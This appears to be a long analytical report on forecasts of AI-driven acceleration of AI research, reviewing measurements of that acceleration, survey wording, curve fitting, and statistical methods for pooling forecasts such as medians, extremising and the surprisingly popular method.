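The groups disagreed most about what acceleration would do to society. Experts' median forecasts for extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID, were more than 36 times as high as superforecasters'. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Experts generally took a tripling to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Superforecasters disagreed about that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent such extreme effects. Measuring the speed of AI research can't settle this disagreement, which is about the effects of faster research.

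METR calls the results only suggestive. With so few participants, one or two people could change a median considerably, and on several questions individual forecasts differed by factors of hundreds or more.

### LEAP's fourth wave

LEAP asked a much larger panel about AI research in November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute designed this wave to gather forecasts about the mechanism behind a possible explosion. The main questions it reports are about companies and data centres, except for one about LiveCodeBench Pro, on which the experts' forecast for 2030 came true almost immediately.

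The median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million, and $32 million by the end of 2040. Growth would average about 7% a year at first and less than 5% a year in the 2030s. One might expect growth to speed up if AI were replacing researchers faster and faster, though a company's value also depends on interest rates and investors' moods. The experts were unsure even about the near future. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance to $13 million or less and a 25% chance to $21 million or more.

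The panel also forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median year was 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters, and all three groups gave a 5% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Experts expected the capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030, close to existing projections. They also expected people with a year's experience or less to remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040.

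These medians describe steady growth, with no sign of an explosion, though they could hide a substantial chance of one.

### What the late-2026 measurements found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has come closest to measuring the feedback loop. A small team spent 11 weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

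Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. However, most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

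OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

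These gains don't clearly show faster progress. The odds of success grew by a factor of 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones. These increases imply that the time horizon doubled every three to seven months, depending on how steeply success rises with the horizon. That range includes METR's existing trend of 4.3 months. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

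*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can ease the computing bottleneck by choosing better experiments. In eight open-ended research tasks, a model designs experiments and draws conclusions while a fixed coding agent does the programming. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) compared with the best human attempt on each task.

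The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores showed no such acceleration and kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns could explain the difference, because when extra computing adds little to a score, even a small gain in score is equivalent to a large saving in computing. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 20 hours of computing and 62 after 40. A model that scores 62 after 20 hours is only two points ahead of the expert at that stage, but its multiplier is 2 because the expert needed twice as long to reach 62. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI's research judgement is accelerating could therefore both be right, if they are using different measures.

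AI did much worse when it had to find its own approach. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The article *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks can miss such weaknesses because they cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

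Other tests of judgement gave similar results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with research that people later published. The models matched people's broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. These tests score models by their agreement with other researchers, so they could penalise a good idea that nobody else had.

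### Which forecasts the new evidence tests

The pilot's forecast of a tripling before 2029 is the easiest to compare with these results, and it is closer to coming true than METR's factor of two suggests. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when the pace of AI progress on Epoch AI's index had already nearly doubled. Together, the two changes put Anthropic's recent pace at almost four times that of 2022 to 2024, or a little under three times with all developers included. However, the forecast is about effective compute rather than a capability index, its baseline goes back to 2018, and it requires the faster pace to last for two years. The 20% and 8% forecasts both look low now, but neither has been proved wrong.

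Even the final outcome will be weak evidence of which group was better informed. It will favour the experts by 2.5 to one if the pace triples, and the superforecasters by only 1.15 to one if it doesn't.

METR's estimate was a clearer surprise for the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Five days after METR published, the forecasters all predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

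The forecasters revised their views quickly, but they may have moved too far. If the true acceleration is a factor of 1.4, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.4, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3. They also used several other extrapolations, which gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028, but they name METR's report as the biggest single influence.

ESPAI's main forecasts remain untested because they are about what happens two years after HLMI, which does not exist yet. They also concern all technology, whereas METR measured progress at one AI company. The new results do bear on the survey's dates for when AI will write machine-learning papers. AI completed nearly half of the short research tasks, which makes 2042 look late, but it failed to invent a good training method, which is a reason not to bring the date forward to next year.

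### No base rate, and evidence behind closed doors

No technology has taken over the research that improves it, so forecasters lack the kind of base rate they have for recessions. Past breaks in technological trends are a weak substitute, because people still did the research after each one. The superforecasters' tiny probabilities for extreme events may partly reflect a habit of starting from how often similar events have happened, which is usually sensible but gives almost no guidance when the cause is new. Specialists have not agreed on an alternative. The AI researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) disagreed substantially about when AI would automate their work.

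Much of the best evidence is also private. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A survey panel has even less to go on. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In a confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who relied on the public statement would have been too confident that the threshold was still ahead.

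Company staff see more of this evidence, but they also have a stake in the answer, because accelerating research can attract investors and regulators. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting that threshold requires progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the team that investigated Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

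Even honest staff may misjudge how much AI helps them. METR thought an Anthropic staff survey used in an earlier risk report was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. This trade-off may be easier to judge than a speed-up, but it was hypothetical.

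Published measurements would let outside forecasters practise on questions that will be answered soon. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A panel could forecast next year's ratings and learn within months whether it was too cautious. But the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the tests behind such judgements are getting harder to build. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies regularly publish indicators of AI's contribution to their research, but has set no date for its own next update.

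## How question wording and averaging produce the headline date

The best-known number from ESPAI is 2047, the year by which researchers in the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. AI Impacts calculated this date from 1,714 people's answers, and it depends on how the organisers worded the question, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers, made several of these choices differently and got a headline date of 2073.

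### Asking for a year or for a probability

Survey organisers can give a probability and ask for the year, or give a year and ask for the probability. Someone with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way. AI Impacts tests whether the format changes the answers by randomly splitting its respondents. In 2023, half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The table compares the two groups' median answers.

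| Chance of HLMI | Years away, according to people asked for a year | Years away, according to people asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |

After curve fitting and averaging, the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 34 years away for people asked to give a probability and 17 years away for people asked to give a year. The published forecast of 24 years gives the two groups equal weight. A government that wanted safeguards ready by the time the chance reached 10% would have until 2028 based on one group's answers and until 2033 based on the other's.

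The effect also appears with a single familiar job, retail sales. Among people asked for the year when machines would have an even chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, only about 15% gave a year after 2043. Among people asked for the probability that machines would be able to do so by 2043, about half gave an answer below 50%.

Grace and colleagues found the same effect in 2016 and 2022, and they don't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts. Part of the cause may be that asking when the chance will reach 10% implies that it will. Someone who doubts this has to write "never", but can simply enter 0% when asked for a probability.

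In their preprint, Grace and colleagues count this sensitivity to wording as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate. They cite a much more extreme case from Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. Graduates who first saw example odds for some very unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so wording probably affects them less.

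### Tasks and occupations

Since HLMI covers every task and occupations consist of tasks, FAOL, which covers every occupation, should come no later than HLMI. Yet the 2023 forecasts give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2023 gap is much smaller at the 10% level, where the dates are 2027 and 2037.

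AI Impacts assigned people to questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions rather than from who answered them. The definitions differed, and only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this could explain the 69-year gap only if they thought disruption very likely. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents estimated dates for four particular jobs and named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They most often named computer and mathematical work, perhaps because people see the obstacles most clearly in their own field.

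Grace and colleagues suggest two further explanations from their test interviews. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may forecast when employers will replace workers, although the question tells them to consider only feasibility.

Another method gives a date close to the HLMI forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates gives a median of 19 more years. This only modestly supports the earlier date, because the method ignores acceleration and an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

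Most people who quote the survey quote only HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates. Journalists did much the same, as in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI Impacts had set the example when Grace (2022) announced the previous survey's results and admitted that the headline forecast "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

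Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers to both questions with equal weight. But if the two groups had different events in mind, the pooled date describes neither. He replies that AI Impacts already pools answers from people asked for a year and people asked for a probability, which also differ widely, so it can't object to pooling in principle. That is fair, but showing 2047 and 2116 side by side at least lets readers see how unstable the forecasts are.

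### Fitting a curve to three points

Each respondent gives only three points, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The analysts need a full curve for each person to combine answers about different years and probabilities. They can't match the raw answers directly, partly because the furthest date was 40 years away for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. That difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so results would stay comparable.

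The answers also need cleaning. Some people wrote "2033" where the form asked for a number of years, and the analysts changed this to 10. They replaced "never" with 100 million years. They also discarded answers in which the probability fell over time, which can't be right, since anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. About 7% of respondents made this mistake at least once.

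AI Impacts then fitted a Gamma distribution to each person's answers. In this distribution, the chance of the event happening at around time t is proportional to

tᵏ⁻¹ × e^(−t/θ)

where k controls the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. With two adjustable numbers, the curve can pass exactly through two of a person's points but usually not all three. The analysts chose the k and θ that minimised

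(error at first point)² + (error at second point)² + (error at third point)²

with each error measured in probability. This formula treats a drop from 10% to zero as no worse than a drop from 50% to 40%, since both add 0.01 to the total. For anyone who wants early warning, the drop to zero is far worse, because it turns a one-in-ten chance into an impossibility.

Suppose Dana thinks HLMI is probably decades away but could arrive very soon. She gives it a 10% chance of arriving within two years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 60. The best-fitting Gamma curve passes almost exactly through her last two points but gives only about a 0.1% chance for the first two years. No Gamma curve can combine a small chance of arrival very soon with a long wait otherwise.

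Adamczewski found that when the curve fitted to a respondent's answers couldn't match all three points, it usually matched two well and missed the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds 777-fold. In another case the odds at the 10% point were wrong by a factor of 13. He judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. A formula based on the log score produces fewer such errors because it penalises changes near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He preferred a more flexible type of curve that passes through all three points.

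None of this made much difference to the pooled forecast, and Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why. Most of the individual fits were acceptable, which probably explains much of it. He developed the flexible curves himself and sells software that includes them, so his finding that they had little effect is more convincing because it goes against his own interest. The Gamma curves are therefore a minor problem for the headline date. They are a bigger problem for identifying individual researchers who expect an early surprise, and the raw 10% answers are a better guide for that.

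### Three ways to average

Once everyone has a curve, the analysts can take each person's probability for a given year and combine them. The median is the middle probability when they are in order, or halfway between the middle two if the number of people is even. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. It converts each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p), and combines the odds of n people as

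O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The group's probability is then O/(1 + O).

The three methods can give very different answers. Suppose seven people give an event a 2% chance and three people give it 60%. The table shows the group forecast under each method and the log-score penalty for each outcome.

| Method | Group forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
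| Median | 2% | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.9% | 2.67 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 19.4% | 1.64 | 0.22 |

Compared with the median, the mean saves 2.27 points if the event happens and costs an extra 0.196 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the mean has the lower expected penalty when

2.27q > 0.196(1 − q)

which is true once q exceeds about 8%. By the same calculation, the median is best of the three when the true chance is below 4%, the geometric mean of odds is best between 4% and 12%, and the mean is best above that. The right choice therefore depends on whether the three worried people know something that the others don't. If they have seen an unreleased model, the mean is much the safest of the three. If they raise the same alarm every year about everything, the median is right to ignore them.

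The methods also respond differently when people change their minds. If the three become 99% sure, the median stays at 2%, while the mean rises to 31% and the geometric mean of odds to 21%. If instead the seven lower their forecasts from 2% to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 18%, but the geometric mean of odds falls below 1%.

The median can also hide a gradual shift in opinion. Suppose members of the majority move from 2% to 60% one at a time:

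| People at 60% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 19% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% |
| 5 | 31% | 31% |
| 6 | 60% | 37% |

The mean rises by about six points with each person who changes their answer, but anyone following only the median would see no change until half the group had moved, and then a jump.

Adamczewski finds the geometric mean of odds appealing in theory, because it treats 0.1% as a very different forecast from 1%. But it makes sense only if people who give such extreme figures mean them literally. It also fails when anyone answers 0%, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%, so he couldn't use it for his main results.

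Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the plain mean only after he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every probability above 90% to 90%. The same change works in the ten-person example, where raising the seven forecasts from 2% to 10% gives a geometric mean of odds of 19.5%, almost exactly the plain mean. He thinks this discards too much, since the survey asks people when the chance will reach 10% and 90%. Still, the comparison shows how little weight the mean gives to confident sceptics.

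Analysts could instead average the years that people give for a fixed probability. The median comes out the same either way, but the mean time until a 50% chance of FAOL becomes 784,000 years, because the analysts entered "never" as 100 million years. About 390 people answered that version of the question, so three "never" answers would be enough to produce a figure that large.

### What averaging does to the real answers

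ESPAI's real answers resemble the ten-person example. These are the raw answers from people asked for a probability:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 10% | 18.3% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 30% | 34.7% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 50% | 54.6% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 6.0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 2% | 12.3% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 10% | 24.7% |

In every row the median is below the mean because a minority expects early arrival. The gap is proportionally largest for the nearest dates, the ones that matter for early warning. The median forecast for FAOL within ten years is zero, so its log-score penalty would be infinite if FAOL arrived by then.

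Adamczewski found that the order reverses for distant years. Most respondents think the event will probably have happened by then, but a minority who expect it much later or never pull the mean down. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, respondents form two large groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so a forecast of 50% would match almost nobody's opinion.

The next table compares his preferred forecast with the original method. He pools HLMI and FAOL, uses the flexible curves and takes the median. The original method keeps the questions separate, uses Gamma curves and takes the mean. His rerun of that method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

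| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 80% date is seven years earlier than the original HLMI forecast, but his 20% date is 17 years later. Someone who wanted to be ready by the time the chance reached 20% would have until 2048 instead of 2031, even though no respondent had changed their answers. Part of the difference comes from adding the FAOL answers and part from using the median.

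Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", so the new dates are not corrections of the old ones. He says he chose the median because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or to probabilities. He is much more confident that published results should show how widely respondents disagree. On his combined curves, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. He notes that some of this spread comes from the different wordings, so the spread overstates how much respondents would disagree if they all answered the same question.

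Readers of the original graphs could easily have missed the disagreement. The shaded band around the main curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it is narrow because there were so many respondents. A band wide enough to contain 95% of individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. The researchers surveyed may not realise how much they disagree either. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of HLMI's timing differed from a typical colleague's. Only 10% thought they differed a lot, while 44% saw little difference.

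Grace and colleagues also found that respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Grace reports that people with these degrees were only 84% as likely as average to take part, so the headline date would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had been equally likely to respond.

The averaging method hardly matters for one of LEAP's forecasts of mathematical progress. Murphy and colleagues, reporting for the Forecasting Research Institute, give a median of 60% for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. If three people forecast 30%, 60% and 81%, their median is 60%, their mean is 57% and their geometric mean of odds is 58%. These figures are close because the forecasts fall on both sides of the middle, but none of them shows the 51-point gap between the lowest and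 highest forecasts.

Experts on either side of that gap could have given very different warnings about the near future. Suppose two experts at the edges of those quarters, at 81% and 30%, each thought a solution was equally likely in every year. The first would have put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at just under 24%, and the second at less than 6%. AI has since solved such a problem, so those forecasts would receive penalties of about 1.4 and 2.9, compared with 2.3 for the median expert's actual forecast of 10%. A reader who saw the upper quartile as well as the median would have known that many experts thought an early solution fairly likely.

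### How old the answers are

Even a well-worded and carefully averaged forecast goes out of date. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016 and its second in the summer of 2022, so for six years the latest ESPAI forecast was the 2016 one. The HLMI date was almost the same in both surveys. Researchers' forecasts may have held steady in between, or they may have moved several years in one direction and then back. Nobody can now tell which, because asking people in 2022 what they had thought in 2019 would mostly have tested their memory.

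Since 2022 the surveys have been more frequent, but publication has become slower. Grace announced the main 2022 results on 4 August, the day after that survey closed. The 2023 survey closed on 24 October, and the preprint appeared about ten weeks later, in January 2024. The peer-reviewed version followed in October 2025. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and posted the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* about 21 months later, apparently in September 2026.

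If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, as METR's trend suggests, they grew about 30-fold in those 21 months. Respondents to the 2024 survey were therefore forecasting at a much earlier stage of AI progress than the one readers saw when the results came out. Going by the dates that Todd gives, their forecast of 2054 for AI solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics became public in the same month as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Publishing earlier would have given people more than a year to question the forecast, though it would not have made the forecast more accurate.

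The old analysis software may have contributed to earlier delays. According to Adamczewski, someone had to run its files by hand, in an order that nobody had written down. But AI Impacts announced his replacement code in December 2024, the month of the survey, so the software is unlikely to explain most of the 21 months.

Figures published quickly can contain errors. The day after the 2022 survey closed, Grace announced a date of 2059, which better data cleaning later changed to 2060. A one-year error is trivial compared with the differences that wording and averaging produce, so AI Impacts could safely have released provisional results from the 2024 survey too.

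A faster survey can still miss important news. METR's result for Mythos, which doubled the longest 80% time horizon, came three days before LEAP's spring 2026 survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute had given respondents the earlier figure as their starting point. The published medians therefore combine forecasts made before the new result with later ones from people who could have seen it.

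## Which ways of combining forecasts give earlier warning

The mean and the median treat every answer alike and use only the forecasts. Other methods adjust the result, give some people more weight or collect extra information. Statisticians usually judge a method by its average accuracy over hundreds of questions, few of them about turning points, so a method can win these comparisons and still give late warning. The ten forecasts from the averaging example, seven of 2% and three of 60%, have a mean of 19.4%. Applied to the same forecasts, the methods below give results from 1.4% to 52%.

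### Extremising

Extremising pushes a pooled probability p away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power a:

new odds = (p / (1 − p))ᵃ

Suppose two people have seen different evidence and each says 67%, which is odds of two to one. Someone who had seen all the evidence would give odds of four to one, or 80%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 67%. Squaring the odds gives the right answer. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved more generally that if calibrated forecasts differ from one another, their average is uncalibrated and underconfident. Random errors make the average even more underconfident, because a forecaster who ought to say 98% has far more room to err downwards than upwards, which pulls the average towards the middle.

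Extremising has performed well in tests on geopolitical questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested an extremising formula on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts, and the formula beat several common ways of pooling. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024) used 462 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. About 500 people answered each question. Extremising cut the Brier score, or average squared error, from 0.098 for the plain mean to 0.061.

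The mean was already on the right side of 50% for 91% of those questions. Extremising improves forecasts on the right side and worsens the others, including forecasts for turning points that happen after most people doubted them. Squaring the odds of the 19.4% forecast gives 5.5%, and cubing them, which worked well on the geopolitical questions, gives 1.4%. Squaring improves the log score by 0.16 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 1.26 if it does, so it improves the expected score only when the true chance is below about 11%. It would also have made one of the XPT's worst misses much worse. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025, and squaring the odds would have cut that to 0.06% and raised the log-score penalty from 3.8 to 7.5.

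For rare events, 50% is the wrong place to start. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is already a strong claim, and if several forecasters reach it from different evidence, the pooled forecast should go up. The formula then becomes

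new odds = base odds × (odds / base odds)ᵃ

With a at 2, the 19.4% forecast changes as follows:

| Base rate | Extremised forecast |
|---|---|
| 5% | 52% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

Economists can use a base rate of about one recession year in seven. Nobody has a comparable base rate for AI taking over AI research, so analysts could defend almost any number in the right-hand column.

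Theory gives some guidance on how far to move the average forecast away from the base rate. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for rules that work reasonably well whatever the forecasters know, provided each extra person's knowledge adds less than the last. If the base rate is known, they recommend multiplying the distance between the mean and the base rate by a factor that approaches √3 (about 1.7) in large groups. With a base rate of 5%, this raises a mean of 19.4% to about 30%. If the base rate is unknown, no method can do much better than the plain average. The blog post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* found that their factor performed well on Metaculus questions.

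But forecasters who share most of their information have less claim to any push. In one of the models that Lichtendahl and colleagues studied, the distance from the base rate grows by a factor of roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between what they know. This has the same form as the effective number of independent forecasters. For 300 experts it is about 2 when ρ is 0.5, and only 1.1 when ρ is 0.9. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, add that when everyone starts from the same biased assumption, extremising can make calibration worse. AI panels have often made the same error together, so their organisers should be reluctant to extremise, especially from 50%.

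### Trimming, and listening to the minority

Trimming discards the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) examined why this helps. Averaging untrained people's forecasts improved their Brier scores by about 0.07 because random errors cancelled out. But averaging also worsened the scores by about 0.02, partly by pulling forecasts towards 50%. Enough trimming almost removed that pull. For superforecasters, trimming made almost no difference.

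In the ten-person example, dropping one forecast from each end lowers the mean from 19.4% to 16.5%. Dropping two from each end gives 11.7%, and dropping three gives 2%, because no 60% forecasts are left. On the Good Judgment questions, Powell and colleagues found that trimming worked close to its best when they discarded 40% of forecasts at each end. An organiser who copied that setting would discard the forecasts of any outlying minority of up to two-fifths of the panel.

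Powell and colleagues also tried the opposite, which worked better. Their formula extremises the mean, then adjusts it according to how lopsided the forecasts are, so a small group far from everyone else can pull the result towards its own forecasts. Past outcomes determine how much weight the minority gets. On the geopolitical questions it got extra weight, and the Brier score fell from 0.061 to 0.046. The pooled forecast was on the right side of 50% for 95% of questions, compared with 91% for ordinary extremising.

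The method would move the group forecast away from the three worried people in the example. It compares the skewness of the forecasts, a measure of lopsidedness, with that of a standard curve that has the same mean and spread. The forecasts have a skewness of 0.87 and the curve 1.43, so the adjustment would lower the group forecast. If one person in a panel of twenty said 60%, it would raise the group forecast. The adjustment therefore favours a view held by a few dissenters, but not one held by nearly a third of the panel. The method also needs many settled questions to establish whether dissenters tend to be right, and AI surveys don't yet have them.

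### Weighting people by their record

In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth as often as they say they will, and poor performers may get none. Tournament organisers do something similar with past forecasts. Satopää and colleagues, for example, weight each forecaster by past accuracy and how often they update.

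Evidence on weighting forecasts is mixed. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) cites research in which teams' pooled forecasts beat prediction markets when analysts gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, then recalibrated the result. But the review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that a simple average of numerical forecasts often outperforms weighted combinations.

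Weighting forecasters by their record in quiet years can be harmful just before a turn. In the log-score example of one event in ten years, the forecaster who said 10% every year beat the one who said 1%. But if the event came in the last year, the 10% forecaster would have had a penalty of 0.95 over the first nine years and the 1% forecaster a penalty of 0.09, so an organiser who weighted by record would have relied mainly on the 1% forecaster.

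A longer record would solve this, but it takes many questions. Suppose the turns in question really happen 20% of the time, and one forecaster always says 20% while another always says 5%. The expected gap between their penalties is

0.2 ln(20/5) + 0.8 ln(80/95) ≈ 0.14 per question

For the record to favour the better forecaster by 20 to one, the total gap in log score has to reach ln 20, or about 3, which takes 21 independent questions on average. Only four of the XPT's questions on AI capabilities have been resolved, and they were far from independent.

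A good general forecasting record doesn't guarantee skill at foreseeing turning points. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) point out that superforecasters proved themselves on questions about events that the tournament's question writers had judged 10% to 90% likely. At the time, nobody had tested whether the same selection and training worked for rare disasters, and they saw sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink as events become rarer. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy across the whole XPT would have given experts and superforecasters nearly the same weight, although the experts did much better on the AI questions.

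Giving more weight to recent forecasts is easier to justify, because it requires no judgement about who is skilled. If everyone starts at 2%, and one person in five moves to 60% after some news while the others don't log in, the mean of all forecasts is 13.6% and the mean of the newest fifth is 60%. The second figure could be an overreaction by the most excitable users, but publishing both would show that opinion had started to move. Metaculus says its standard displayed forecast already favours recent answers. A panel that answers all at once, such as LEAP, gains nothing from this method between surveys.

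### Asking what other people will say

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find an informed minority without knowing anyone's track record. They ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than they predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a higher share of yes votes than there actually is, so "no" wins as the surprisingly popular answer.

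Suppose a survey asks ten experts whether an AI system will cross some threshold by 2028. Seven say no and predict that 10% of the panel will say yes. Three say yes and predict 25%. The average prediction is

(7 × 10% + 3 × 25%) / 10 = 14.5%

The actual share of yes answers is 30%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular, although it lost the vote by seven to three.

The surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting over 490 questions. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, and cut errors on general knowledge by only 14%. Its results on art prices are the most relevant to rare turning points. Both professionals and laypeople knew that expensive works are rare, so most of them guessed low when unsure. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the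 time. Each person had sensibly allowed for the base rate, and majority voting repeated that allowance for every voter. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

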